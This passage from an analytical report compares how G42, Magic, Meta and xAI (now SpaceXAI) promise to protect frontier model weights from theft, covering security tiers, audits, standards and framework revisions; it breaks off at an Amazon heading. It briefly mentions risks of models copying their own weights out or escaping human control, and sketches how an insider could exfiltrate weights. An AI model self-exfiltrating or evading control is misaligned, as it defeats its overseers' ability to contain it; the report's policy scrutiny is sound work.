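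G42's framework has one capability threshold for biological weapons and another for cyberattacks, and both require security level 2. G42 must reach that level before a model reaches either threshold, and if it can't, it must stop developing the model's abilities further. This is a stricter deadline than Microsoft's, which is deployment. If security is ready but the safeguards against misuse by customers aren't, G42 has to restrict the model's deployment but doesn't have to stop development.

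To keep this promise, G42 has to know when a model is approaching the threshold. It tests models throughout their development and writes an internal report on its most advanced ones at least every six months. If a G42 model does worse on relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that is definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. Such a model can stay at level 1, which requires no controls, though G42 surely has passwords and firewalls anyway. Microsoft, by contrast, gives baseline protection to every model in its framework's scope.

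None of G42's thresholds yet requires level 3 or level 4 security. When a model reaches one of the existing thresholds, G42 will revise the framework to add a more advanced threshold that requires stronger security, such as level 3. The company would then have to write its next rule while already handling a dangerous model, and would be under more pressure to choose a rule it could meet.

### How strong is G42's level 2?

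Level 2 is the first of G42's tiers with any controls, and its list of attackers covers malicious individuals and organisations ("state sponsored, organized crime, terrorist, etc."). Read literally, G42 is promising that any state-sponsored thief, however skilled or well funded, would be highly unlikely to succeed, which is a very strong promise for that tier. It would require at least SL4 on RAND's scale, and perhaps SL5, which no company could achieve in early 2026.

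G42's separate networks, permissions by role and simulated attacks are useful, but they fall far short of RAND's SL4, which relies on special hardware and four independent layers of security. G42 doesn't list encryption until level 3, although RAND asks companies to attempt it at SL1. G42 may well encrypt the weights earlier, but its framework doesn't require it to.

G42 could have meant that level 2 deals only with routine state hacking and level 3 with "concerted" attempts, which would make sense of the scale. Hackers who work for a government often use ordinary methods against many targets at once, and a company can stop much of that without being able to resist an operation aimed at its own servers. Anthropic drew this distinction in the version of its policy that METR quoted in December 2025, where the standard covered state-sponsored programmes only if they used "broad-based and non-targeted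 techniques". But G42's definition of level 2 contains no such limit, so a critic could still hold G42 to the broader promise if a state stole the weights.

Levels 3 and 4 are even harder to tell apart. Both require G42 to resist concerted attempts with state support. Level 3 covers weights and key algorithmic secrets, while level 4 mentions only weights, so on paper the top level protects slightly less against the same attacker. This is probably careless drafting, since G42 describes level 4 as its maximum. It has no practical effect until G42 defines the controls, but the objectives as written get no stricter after level 3, or even after level 2 if level 2's wording is taken literally.

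At level 3, the controls also fall short of the objective. Approval by several people comes from RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders. G42 adds a "zero-trust" system, which doesn't trust a request merely because it comes from inside the company's network. These are sensible defences against a stolen password or a dishonest employee, but RAND would add much more to stop a state that can break widely trusted software.

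Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks against a list of criteria and reached a similar verdict. They gave G42 90% for describing what its security should achieve, 50% for defining the measures precisely, and 10% for showing that the measures would be enough. SaferAI's earlier work for G42 is a reason to treat the 90% with some caution, but it hardly casts doubt on the low score. The 10% reflects a real weakness, because G42 plans simulated attacks to find faults but doesn't explain in advance why its controls should stop the attackers it names.

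### G42's audits and phased rollout

G42 promises more outside checking than Microsoft does. It plans annual internal and external audits of whether it follows its framework, and an annual outside review of whether the framework is adequate. Stelling and colleagues gave it 90% for involving external auditors. G42 also promises to publish an annual transparency report and share more detailed information with the government of the United Arab Emirates. These promises don't guarantee that the public will see the audit results. Auditing compliance would also be difficult at level 2, because the auditor would first have to decide which state-sponsored attackers count.

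G42's Frontier AI Governance Board oversees the work. According to Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, the company's chief responsible AI officer, head of responsible AI, head of technology risk and general counsel lead the board. The board proposes changes to the framework, and G42's executive leadership committee approves them.

In its online summary, G42 divides the rollout into three phases. It would spend the first six months setting up governance and basic security and defining dangerous abilities. Between six and twelve months, it would expand its safeguards, simulated attacks and monitoring. After a year, it would move to continuous improvement and work with outsiders. If the rollout began when G42 announced the framework, the second phase should have ended in February 2026, and the first annual transparency report should have appeared around the same time.

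The governance board was in place from the start, as G42 announced in its press release. The online summary describes the rollout phases as plans and gives no completion dates, audit findings or results from a transparency report. G42 may still have met its deadlines, since it could easily have published this information elsewhere or given it only to its government, but the summary gives little indication of whether level 2 is in place yet.

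### Magic's "if and when"

The coding start-up Magic calls its framework the AGI Readiness Policy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The policy covers cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy themselves and keep themselves running, and potentially biological weapons. In the passage METR quotes, Magic promises security measures "based on recommendations" in RAND's report, but only "if and when we observe evidence" that its models are proficient in one of these areas.

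Magic says it would better protect its weights and code, making theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". It would also divide up its internal systems, with strong access controls and authentication, so that fewer people could reach the training environments, code and weights.

Magic commits to adopting measures derived from the RAND report, which is more than Microsoft promised in 2025, when it listed the report among several sources. But RAND sorts its recommendations into five security levels (SL1 to SL5) and Magic doesn't choose one, so it isn't using the report as a benchmark. Protection against non-state actors would roughly match SL3 if it included well-funded criminal gangs, and protection against states would mean SL4 or SL5. Magic promises state-level protection "eventually", but gives no date or level of danger by which it must be ready.

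The greater difficulty is that Magic's promise takes effect only after the company observes a dangerous ability, when the weights that hold it already exist. Most of the security measures that RAND called urgent take up to about a year to build. Magic's policy therefore allows a period in which the company knows that its model is dangerous but hasn't finished protecting it. Someone who stole the weights during that period would have the dangerous model, and someone who stole them a little earlier might have a version that needs only some further training to become dangerous.

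The trigger also depends on tests that Magic had not yet developed. The company committed to creating detailed evaluations of dangerous abilities before it deployed frontier coding models, but it could train such a model and use it internally before the evaluations were ready. Without them, it might not see the evidence that would trigger the security measures. According to METR, Magic relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, which makes the evidence less subjective once the tests exist.

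Magic's own reasoning supports acting earlier. The company plans to put particular emphasis on information security because its other safeguards depend on keeping possession of the model. It may already have good security, since a start-up has strong commercial reasons to guard its code and weights, but its policy doesn't commit it to a minimum level of protection in the meantime.

A pause in development could make up for some of this by limiting what a thief could steal. METR counts Magic among the companies with conditions for halting development, but not among those with conditions for halting deployment. Microsoft and G42 appear in both groups.

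METR still included Magic's policy among the twelve published frameworks in December 2025, but that doesn't establish that Magic was still training frontier models or that anyone at the company was applying the policy. The promise takes effect only "if and when" a model proves dangerous, so a company that had stopped building frontier models could leave the policy online for years without having to carry out any of it.

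## What does Meta promise, and what did its 2026 revision change?

Meta also grades its security by how dangerous a model is, but it has changed its promises far more than Microsoft has. Meta (2025) published its *Frontier AI Framework* on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. Meta promised to limit access to the weights of its most dangerous models to a small number of experts, and to stop developing those models until it found adequate safeguards. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the first document on 7 April 2026, drops the limit on access and lets development continue under safeguards. Meta also names the officers responsible there, and promises baseline weight controls for the frontier models it releases and public reports that describe its weight security.

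The 2026 text is version 2. Meta was still using it on 9 July 2026, when its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) rated a new model against it. Meta has to update the framework at least every twelve months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate or staff aren't following it. The next update is therefore due by April 2027.

### How Meta rates a model

Meta sorts its frontier models into three levels: moderate (now "moderate or lower"), high and critical. The ratings cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and, since 2026, loss of control, meaning AI that people can no longer direct or shut down. Under the 2026 version, Meta, like Microsoft, bases the rating on tests of the model without its safeguards and uses it to determine how secure the weights must be.

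In 2025 a model counted as high if it gave significant help with a "threat scenario", Meta's term for a path by which someone might cause a catastrophe. It counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" such a scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that particular model, and if Meta couldn't reduce the risk in the deployment it had planned. That was a very high bar, because a model could be extremely useful to a terrorist group and still not be critical if the group might have managed some other way.

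Meta now rates a model high if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, that is, be a material factor in it. It rates a model critical if continued development alone could do so. A model can also still be rated critical under the old "uniquely enable" test.

The new test partly closes a loophole. Under the 2025 wording, Meta could avoid a critical rating by planning a narrower deployment, such as offering the model only to trusted partners. Meta can still avoid a critical rating under the old test this way, but a model that is dangerous during development is now rated critical whatever Meta plans to do with it.

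Meta also widened the set of models the framework covers. The 2025 definition covered models that exceed the most advanced ones, which a company that trails its rivals may never have. The 2026 definition includes models likely to be more capable than Meta's earlier ones in a dangerous area, models at least as advanced as one Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards, and any model trained with at least 10^26 operations.

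The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, rated the first model in Meta's Muse family high for chemical and biological risks before safeguards. In July Meta gave that model's successor the same rating and couldn't rule out a high rating for cyberattacks as well. Meta released both models after adding safeguards against misuse. Because of these ratings, its security promise for the high level already applies to weights it holds.

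### The two security columns

Both versions contain a table that pairs each level with security measures.

| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Depends on how Meta plans to release the model | Depends on how Meta plans to deploy the model |
| High | Access only for "a core research team", plus protections against hacking and exfiltration | "Initiate protocols for heightened access controls", plus protections against tampering and exfiltration |
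| Critical | Access only for "a small number of experts", plus protections against hacking and exfiltration as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable" | Initiate the same kind of protocols, under the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk, to prevent tampering and exfiltration as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable" |

The moderate row has barely changed. It makes some sense for a company that sometimes publishes weights.

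The wording in the other two rows became much less precise. "A core research team" and "a small number of experts" are vague, but they set some upper limit, and an auditor could compare them with the list of people who have access. Suppose 400 employees can read a model's weights when testers rate it critical, and Meta revokes access for 50 of them. The remaining 350 could hardly be called a small number of experts, but Meta would have heightened its access controls and could say it had kept the 2026 promise.

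"Initiate protocols" also commits Meta only to starting a process, with no date for finishing it. "Heightened" means higher than some normal level, which Meta doesn't describe. In the 2025 version, access narrowed from a team at one level to a few experts at the next. The 2026 revision uses the same phrase in both rows, and the critical row adds only supervision by a senior officer.

At the critical level Meta now promises only access controls, while at the high level it still promises both access controls and "security protections". Access controls determine who may open a file, while protections could include encrypting it or watching for large transfers. The omission is probably a drafting error, since Meta is unlikely to remove protections as a model becomes more dangerous. But if California's SB 53 applies to Meta, the company has to comply with the text as written.

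One change of wording is an improvement. Meta replaced "hacking" with "tampering", which SB 53 also requires frameworks to address.

### "Commercially practicable"

In the critical row, Meta promises to prevent tampering and exfiltration only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The technical condition is reasonable, since RAND's SL5 was not yet achievable.

The phrase "commercially practicable" is harder to defend because it lets Meta leave out a measure that would work but costs too much or slows its products. Keeping the weights on an isolated network might be one example. Meta sets no budget or test for what is practicable and doesn't specify who decides.

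The high row has no such qualifier. Read literally, Meta promises to protect the weights of a high-risk model unconditionally, but those of a critical one only if the business can afford it, which is the wrong way round. Meta doesn't explain the difference, but most likely it can already afford the protections it has in mind for the high level, whereas a critical model might need defences against a state.

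The 2025 version already had the qualifier, but there it weakened less of the commitment. Meta wrote that access "is strictly limited to a small number of experts", and the qualifier most naturally applied only to the security protections mentioned afterwards. On that reading, Meta had to restrict access to a few people however expensive the protections were. The 2026 version removes that limit, so the only unconditional part of its critical row is the promise to initiate protocols.

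Meta has a decent reply based on its own text, which allows it to deploy a critical model or continue developing it only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta could argue that if proper security is too expensive, it can't deploy the model or develop it further, so the qualifier doesn't let it continue with weak defences. This argument works only if Meta counts the risk of theft when deciding whether its safeguards are good enough.

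### Why did Meta drop the access limits?

Meta doesn't list the removal of the limits in the framework's change log, although it promises to justify its updates there. The log covers the new name, the new risk thresholds, the named officers and the new reports. On security, it mentions only that Meta will initiate processes "commensurate with the threshold".

Meta comes closest to an explanation in its discussion of critical models, where it argues that strictly reducing access to the weights is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", which requires a broader team to interact with the model. In 2025 the two promises were compatible because development would stop and a few experts would keep access while they looked for safeguards. Once Meta decided that development could continue, the limit on access would have hindered it.

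This explains only the critical row. At the high level, the 2025 version allowed development to continue, and Meta evidently thought a core research team was enough to carry it out. Meta gives no reason for dropping the limit to that team.

The argument also relies on the assumption that interacting with a model requires access to its weights. Under RAND's SL3, engineers can send a model prompts, test it and even start a training run without being able to copy the weights. Some people do need closer access, for instance to repair a training run that has gone wrong, and Meta may know from experience that this group is large. But it could have kept a limit on who can copy the weights and let everyone else work without that access. Microsoft has such a limit and evidently expects to keep developing its most capable models.

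### From "stop" to "develop with mitigations"

Under the 2025 version, Meta would pause work on a model that appeared to reach the critical level. It would then try to reduce the risk and check whether any other barrier would keep the threat scenario from leading to catastrophe. If it found one, it would add a new scenario to the framework and rate the model again, possibly at the high level. If it found none, it would stop developing the model, but only until it had adequate safeguards.

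The heading for critical models is now "Develop with Mitigations". Meta will continue development only if it has completed its risk assessments and has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Read strictly, this still requires Meta to stop until the safeguards work. But a critical rating used to halt development until someone justified restarting it. Now Meta's own officers judge whether the safeguards are good enough for development to continue.

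The 2026 revision changed the heading for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". This is a smaller change than it seems, because the 2025 version already required Meta to reduce such a model's risk to moderate, after which Meta could presumably release it.

The new rule is least clear about weight security. Suppose testers rate a model's biological weapons risk as critical. Meta trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and tests the refusals thoroughly, but its security team believes a criminal gang could still steal the weights. It is unclear whether Meta may continue developing the model.

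One passage suggests that Meta would have to secure the weights before continuing development. For chemical and biological risks, Meta defines "critical" partly as performance that could contribute to a threat scenario before full deployment, "including scenarios involving weight exfiltration". Refusals do little to reduce that risk because a thief can remove them, so Meta would need to prevent the theft itself. However, the table and the change log require Meta to *validate* its safeguards but only to *initiate* its security processes, so the company could argue that development may continue while the security upgrade is unfinished. Meta's section on cyberattacks doesn't mention theft of the model's weights.

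The definition also seems inconsistent with Meta's ratings. If a model's biological knowledge is dangerous enough to earn a high rating, a thief with a copy could presumably use that knowledge too, which would seem to make the model critical. Yet Meta rated Muse Spark high. It may have judged theft too unlikely to count, or it may apply the definition more narrowly than the wording suggests. If the likelihood of theft affects the rating, then the rating depends partly on how secure the model already is.

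Like Microsoft, Meta ties its deadline for the stronger security to deployment, and the measures for a model's level must be in place before Meta considers deploying it. Meta counts use by its own staff as deployment, so the deadline should fall well before a public launch. Meta's promises cover the training period less well. It writes that strong weight security is "important" while a potentially catastrophic model is in development, but does not commit to providing it. It adds that a model which reaches a threshold would need safeguards throughout its life, but does not say how soon after the test they must be ready. OpenAI is clearer. In the passage METR quotes, it requires appropriate security controls for its own "High" models while they are still in development.

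### Named officers, a baseline and public reports

Meta's 8 April announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), called the new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous". That is a fair description of the wider coverage and the reporting rules, and some of these additions also help with weight security.

Under the 2025 version, an unnamed "leadership team" approved releases. The 2026 version makes the Chief AI Officer responsible for the whole process of testing and safeguards, which the Director of Alignment and Risk carries out. Together they assign each model's risk level, which determines its security. If a critical model's weights leaked, it would be clear who had been responsible for overseeing the access controls. But the Chief AI Officer also approves deployments, so the person who supervises a model's security is under pressure to launch it.

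Meta is also developing a channel through which employees can report breaches of the framework anonymously and with protection against retaliation. An engineer could use it to report that too many people can copy the weights. Reports go to Meta's internal governance team and the same two officers, so a complaint about either officer would reach that officer. The board of directors oversees compliance, but Meta doesn't commit to an outside audit of its weight security, whereas G42 commits to one for its whole framework.

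For frontier models it releases, Meta now maintains processes to ensure "a baseline of controls" against exfiltration and tampering by people inside and outside the company. The 2025 version had no equivalent, so a model in the moderate row could in principle have had no promised protection. Meta doesn't list the controls. It also calls a model that only its own staff use "deployed" but not "released", so the baseline may not cover powerful internal models.

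The reporting rules are the most useful addition for outsiders. Meta must publish a preparedness report for each frontier model release, open or closed, that sets out its tests, safeguards and reasons for deployment. The rule covers models trained from scratch and updates that use much more computing power, cross a risk threshold or add significant dangerous abilities. Each report must summarize Meta's approach to weight security and its practices against internal and external threats. Meta may remove trade secrets and other sensitive material, but it must explain the cuts as far as it safely can.

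The word "overview" lets Meta decide how much detail to give, and the July report on Muse Spark 1.1 covers security in two sentences. Still, because Meta has to write something about its security with every major release, critics get a regular chance to ask for more. For models used only inside the company, the framework doesn't provide for a public report, only for a summary of the risks to "relevant authorities" where Meta thinks this appropriate.

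Meta must also update a report promptly if an event materially changes its assessment of the risk. Its examples are a major incident involving the model and a move from closed to open release. The second may soon matter for Muse Wonder, a model Meta announced in October 2026. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had not said whether it would publish the weights. Meta doesn't list theft as an example, but it would be hard to argue that losing the weights of a high-risk model leaves the risk unchanged. On that reading, Meta has promised more than SB 53 requires, since the state law requires developers to report stolen weights only if the breach leads to death or injury.

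### No attacker and no RAND level

Neither version cites RAND's report or its security levels. The 2025 version doesn't describe the thieves its security should stop, and the 2026 version refers only to internal and external ones. METR's comparison places Meta's 2025 promises beside Anthropic's list of potential thieves, which includes politically motivated hackers, organised crime, terrorist groups, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees.

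When Meta considers who might misuse a model, it distinguishes states from other groups and highly skilled people from less skilled ones. It could apply the same distinctions to people who might steal the weights. Meta also mentions that a model might exploit a security flaw to copy its own weights out during testing or use, but it lists this among emerging risks that need more research and has no threshold for it yet.

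The high row doesn't name an attacker, so protections "to prevent" exfiltration can be read in two ways. They could be protections that stop everyone, including the best intelligence agencies, or protections that make theft somewhat harder, which every company has. Microsoft's "most cybercrime groups" is also imprecise, but a security tester could imitate such a group and see whether it got through, while a tester at Meta would first have to ask which attacker to imitate.

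Meta describes its safeguards as adaptive, so that it can choose the measures that suit each case, and it withholds the details of its threat scenarios while it works out how to balance transparency against security. These are good reasons not to publish a full list of controls, which would help attackers and soon go out of date, but much weaker reasons not to say which kinds of attacker Meta intends to keep out. Naming criminal gangs, for example, would give a gang no useful information.

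## What does xAI promise, and how has the promise changed?

xAI, which makes the Grok models, names the kinds of thief that Meta leaves out. From August 2025 to June 2026 it even claimed that its security was already good enough to stop one of them. It then dropped that claim and promised to maintain a documented Security Goal, the list of attackers to withstand that the EU Code requires. The new text covers more kinds of attacker, but it is much harder to prove wrong.

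### From an intention to a claim

xAI published its first draft on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. It wrote that it did "intend to implement" security standards "sufficient to prevent Grok from being stolen by a motivated non-state actor". The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it promised nothing about the weights xAI already had. The company also said it would publish an update within three months. Ten days later xAI put out a second draft with the same security sentence and the same deadline, which it missed by three months.

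In the version of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) replaced the intention with a claim that it "has implemented" standards sufficient against the same attacker. It also replaced "Grok" with "critical model information" as the thing being protected. It didn't define the new phrase, which must include the weights. It listed no controls and gave no reasons for thinking the standards were sufficient.

xAI (2025) repeated the claim on 30 December 2025 in a version written to comply with California's SB 53, whose duties began two days later. This time it added some practices: encryption of the weights, role-based access controls (which let staff open only what their jobs require) and real-time monitoring "to prevent unauthorized transfer". SB 53 also asks about unauthorised modification of weights, which the passage doesn't mention, although access controls do limit who can alter a file.

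In the 30 June 2026 version, which appears to be the latest, xAI (2026) kept the three practices, removed the claim that they were sufficient, and added the Security Goal and two outside standards.

| Date | What xAI wrote about theft | Controls or standards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 February 2025 (drafts) | "Intend to implement" standards sufficient against "a motivated non-state actor" | None |
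| 20 August 2025 | "Has implemented" such standards | None for theft; unspecified measures against copying the model's reasoning |
| 30 December 2025 | Same claim | Adds encryption, role-based access and real-time monitoring |
| 30 June 2026 | "Will maintain a documented Security Goal"; no claim of sufficiency | Adds NIST 800-171 Rev. 3 and SOC 2 Type II |

### What would prove each version wrong?

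In the August 2025 text, xAI said its security was sufficient to prevent criminals from stealing its model weights. If a criminal gang broke into xAI's servers and copied the weights of its newest model, the theft would show that this claim was false.

Under the June 2026 text, the same theft might not contradict any of xAI's promises. xAI could still have a document that names criminal gangs as attackers, and it could still encrypt its weights, restrict access by role and monitor transfers. The company promises that its Security Goal will identify the attackers its protections are "designed" to stop, and it could keep that promise even if the protections failed.

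The list of controls is easier to check than the goal. An auditor could find out in a day or two whether the weights are encrypted, but wouldn't learn from that how skilled a thief xAI could keep out. Encryption does little against someone who also has the keys.

The change is defensible. No company can be certain of stopping every criminal gang, and a claim without evidence can make customers and regulators too confident. By 2026, xAI also had legal reasons to be careful. SB 53 penalises some materially false statements about how a developer follows its framework, and xAI's new parent company had just sold shares to the public, so investors could sue it for misleading them. But xAI could have replaced the claim with a more modest one, such as that outside testers had tried and failed to steal the weights.

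### The missing Security Goal

The Security Goal in the June 2026 text covers four kinds of attacker: "sophisticated non-state actors, insider threats, state-sponsored actors and other foreseeable actors". xAI will review the goal at least once a year.

This list is broader than the EU Code requires, because the Code lets each company decide whether to include states. xAI also added insiders, who were absent from all its earlier versions.

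However, xAI publishes only a description of what the document will contain, not the goal. The description leaves out how much money or skill each attacker has and how likely the security must be to stop them. As with G42's level 2, readers can't tell whether "state-sponsored" covers only routine hacking or also the top-priority operations that no company could yet withstand.

G42 wrote that a theft should be "highly unlikely", but xAI has not published such a standard. xAI may set one in the goal itself, which the EU's AI Office should see in xAI's Model Reports.

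### What NIST 800-171 covers

xAI writes that it adopted its security standards "based on the NIST 800-171 Rev.3 framework". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote this standard for companies and universities that hold sensitive but unclassified government information, such as the engineering drawings for a military vehicle. It published the third revision in May 2024.

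The standard has 97 requirements in 17 groups, which NIST drew mainly from SP 800-53, the larger catalogue that Microsoft cites. An organisation must limit access to people who need it, require more than a password to log in, keep and review logs, screen staff before giving them access, encrypt the information in storage and in transit, and prepare for incidents. To check a requirement, an assessor reads the organisation's documents, interviews its staff and tests the system, for instance by trying to log in without a second factor.

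A company that did all of this properly would protect its weights better than many do. Meeting the standard still wouldn't show that it could stop a determined thief, because NIST wrote the standard for ordinary sensitive information. NIST published a supplement, SP 800-172, with stronger requirements for information that the most capable and persistent attackers are likely to pursue. xAI names state-sponsored attackers in its goal but cites only the basic standard.

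Weights are also harder to keep encrypted than engineering drawings. A drawing can stay encrypted until somebody opens it, but a model that serves customers sits in the memory of many chips all day. NIST 800-171 requires encryption in storage and in transit but not during computation, so an attacker who takes over one of those machines might be able to read the weights from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this, but xAI doesn't mention it.

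The phrase "based on" weakens the commitment further. A company could use it whether it meets all 97 requirements or starts from them and skips the hardest 20. Revision 3 also leaves some details open, such as how often to review accounts. A government agency can set these details for its contractors, but a company that adopts the standard voluntarily can choose its own.

xAI may have had reasons to adopt the standard that have nothing to do with stolen weights. On its page for government customers, SpaceXSI, as the company now calls itself, offers its models for use in "classified and unclassified environments". Federal contractors often have to follow NIST 800-171 when they handle the government's information. That would be a perfectly good reason to follow it, but the systems that hold government data and the systems that hold weights may not be the same ones.

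### What a SOC 2 Type II report tests

In the June 2026 text, xAI adds that "SOC 2 Type II evaluations" support its standards. For a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm examines how a company protects its systems and its customers' data, using criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the company can also ask the firm to examine availability, confidentiality, privacy and whether its systems process data correctly.

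The company describes its system and lists the controls it uses to meet the criteria. In a Type I report, the accountants judge whether those controls are suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type II report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. For example, if a company promises to close a departing employee's account within a day, the accountants might pick 25 people who left during the period and check when their accounts closed.

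This is the first outside check in the security passages of xAI's frameworks. It is a real improvement because a Type II report is evidence that staff follow the company's rules in practice, which a claim or a list of controls cannot show.

The accountants test the controls the company chose, on the systems it put in scope, but they don't try to steal anything. A report on the service that customers pay for might leave out the training cluster, where the newest and most capable weights are. The accountants can also record that some controls failed and still give a favourable overall opinion. xAI's framework doesn't identify the systems and period covered, the optional criteria used or the result. Companies usually share the full report only with customers who agree to keep it confidential.

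A gang could bribe an engineer whose manager has approved access to the weights. The engineer would log in with a second factor, and the system would record everything. An assessor could find every NIST requirement met, and the accountants could find that the controls had worked all year. Whether the theft succeeded would depend instead on whether one person could copy the file alone and how fast it could leave the system.

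xAI's model card for Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, places it in a "1.5T-scale model family", which presumably means about 1.5 trillion parameters. If each takes up one byte, the weights fill 1.5 terabytes, and a connection that carries a gigabyte a second could move them in 25 minutes. Real-time monitoring would help only if it blocked the transfer automatically or somebody reacted within that time. xAI doesn't mention limiting the data that leaves its systems or requiring two people to approve a copy, both of which appear in RAND's higher security levels.

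### Does the new text answer the critics?

Within weeks, critics called the August 2025 claim implausible, because very few technology companies can keep out a determined criminal group and even Google didn't claim to. They also objected that xAI offered no evidence. It could have let an auditor inspect its security and comment publicly, published the results of simulated attacks with sensitive details removed, or explained its reasoning. xAI also didn't describe any plan for improving its security as its models became more dangerous. Reported incidents at the company around the same time added to the doubts.

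Their best argument was that a company that can't stop its own staff from taking the weights can't stop a motivated outsider either, because the outsider can bribe, threaten or trick an employee. xAI's claim covered only "non-state" thieves and didn't mention insiders, but it could be true only if xAI had also protected the weights from insiders. RAND likewise puts insiders and cybercrime syndicates at the same security level, SL3.

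The comparison with Google is less convincing. A company may keep quiet about good security to avoid provoking attackers or inviting lawsuits, so Google's silence is weak evidence about what is achievable.

The June 2026 text addresses some of this. It mentions insiders, and the SOC 2 evaluations provide some outside evidence, although readers can't see the results. It also includes a yearly review of the Security Goal, which could lead to stronger protection but doesn't have to.

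In the December version of its framework, xAI claimed to be secure against non-state thieves. It has since withdrawn that claim. The framework contains no change log, so a reader who hadn't seen the December version wouldn't know that xAI had ever made it. The company may still believe the claim and have removed it on legal advice, or it may have looked again and found that the claim was wrong. California requires large developers to publish their reasons when they make a material change to a framework, and this change looks material.

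### One standard for every model

xAI doesn't grade its protection by how dangerous a model is. The Security Goal, the standards and the listed controls apply in the same way to a weak model and to one that could help someone build a biological weapon. (xAI has published the weights of some older Grok models, and secrecy can't protect those any more.)

xAI's single standard has a clear advantage over a conditional promise like Magic's because the protection should already be in place during training, rather than built in a hurry after the test results arrive. However, the security passage doesn't require xAI to do more when the results are alarming.

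SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. The company ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products, so the score is close to what someone who stole the weights would get. In its February 2025 drafts, xAI put the average score of expert virologists, tested in their own areas of expertise, at 22.1%. The two figures may come from different formats of the test, so the gap could be smaller than it looks.

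SpaceXAI concluded that Grok 4.6 was below its framework's safety thresholds and would give only limited help to someone already trained. Even if that is right, a later model may cross those thresholds, and the promised protection for its weights would be the same as for Grok 4.6's. The Grok 4.6 card has no section on how the company protects the weights, which Meta's reports now have to cover.

xAI mentions that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether to accept a risk, but it neither sets out the tiers nor attaches security measures to them, as the EU Code asks. It may have given the AI Office a fuller version.

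xAI does have a general rule that could fill part of the gap. It will develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the model's systemic risks acceptable, taking into account whether the safeguards are sufficient for the level of risk. If a model was so dangerous that its theft would be a catastrophe, weak security ought to make the risk unacceptable, and xAI would have to stop developing the model. But the passage on accepting risks doesn't mention theft, and its examples of what xAI may do concern customers, such as offering some features only to trusted partners. The company could decide that a model was safe to sell without asking whether anyone could steal it.

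### The clause on reasoning traces

Since August 2025, xAI has also promised measures against "the large-scale extraction and distillation of reasoning traces". A reasoning trace is the working that a model writes out before it answers, such as the steps of a calculation or the approaches it tried and rejected. Someone who collects many traces can use them to train another model, which is called distillation.

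xAI's justification is that this is a quick way to reproduce advanced abilities with far less computing power than the original model needed. It cites the paper on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers trained smaller models on R1's outputs and made them much better at mathematics and programming. A trace is more useful for this purpose than a bare answer, because it shows the imitator how to get there.

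The thief here is a customer, or somebody with hundreds of customer accounts, so the defences are different. A company could hide the traces or show only a summary, limit how many questions an account can ask, or look for groups of accounts that send similar questions around the clock. xAI doesn't say which of these it does, and the clause has hardly changed in three versions. xAI also doesn't define "large-scale", though the term clearly excludes a customer who saves a few traces.

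The clause is not a promise about weight security, and success here would not show that xAI could stop someone from copying the file.

### Who is bound after the merger with SpaceX?

xAI has changed owner once and name twice since it wrote the December 2025 version. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026, on terms that the companies did not disclose, according to Fortune (2026). In May, Musk wrote that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company", as Stocktwits' *SpaceXAI Takes Off* (2026) reported. The combined company listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

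The June framework nevertheless came from "xAI LLC". The business took the name SpaceXAI on 6 July, six days after the framework took effect (Engadget, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). In its August model card, SpaceXAI said that the new name was only a trading name of XAI LLC, and it applied the framework to Grok 4.6. The legal entity that made the promises therefore still existed at that point, whatever Musk meant by "dissolved", and a new trading name doesn't release a company from its commitments. On 4 October, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence", Musk said that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI (Chu, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, 2026).

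The purchase probably strengthens California's legal authority over xAI. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates, and SpaceX earns billions, so a drop in xAI's own revenue can no longer take it below the law's threshold.

It is less clear who else in the group has to follow the framework, which mentions neither SpaceX nor the coding start-up Cursor. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that SpaceX had acquired Cursor and that Grok 4.5 was "trained alongside" it. The two businesses also developed Grok 4.6 together. If Cursor's engineers can reach the weights, or its servers hold a copy, the promised controls need to cover them too. xAI could treat those engineers as insiders under its Security Goal and apply the same rules to them, but it hasn't publicly committed to this.

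## Which developers describe general cybersecurity controls?

xAI names several kinds of attacker but lists few controls. Amazon does the reverse: it describes its servers, encryption and access rules in detail, but doesn't specify which thieves they should stop. Cohere describes the security of a company that sells to businesses, and adds tighter limits on access to unreleased weights. NVIDIA has one sentence on who may use the weights of a frontier model, and Naver has nothing on the subject.

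METR's December 2025 comparison found weight security in eleven of the twelve published frameworks, all except Naver's. A single sentence was enough to be counted, which is all NVIDIA wrote on the subject, while Amazon wrote several pages. METR also found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve. Cohere, NVIDIA and Naver have none, so they haven't defined a level of danger at which they must protect weights better.

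Amazon does have thresholds, for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Its framework describes the company's current security far more specifically than the extra security Amazon promises once a model crosses a threshold.

### What would a thief face at Amazon?

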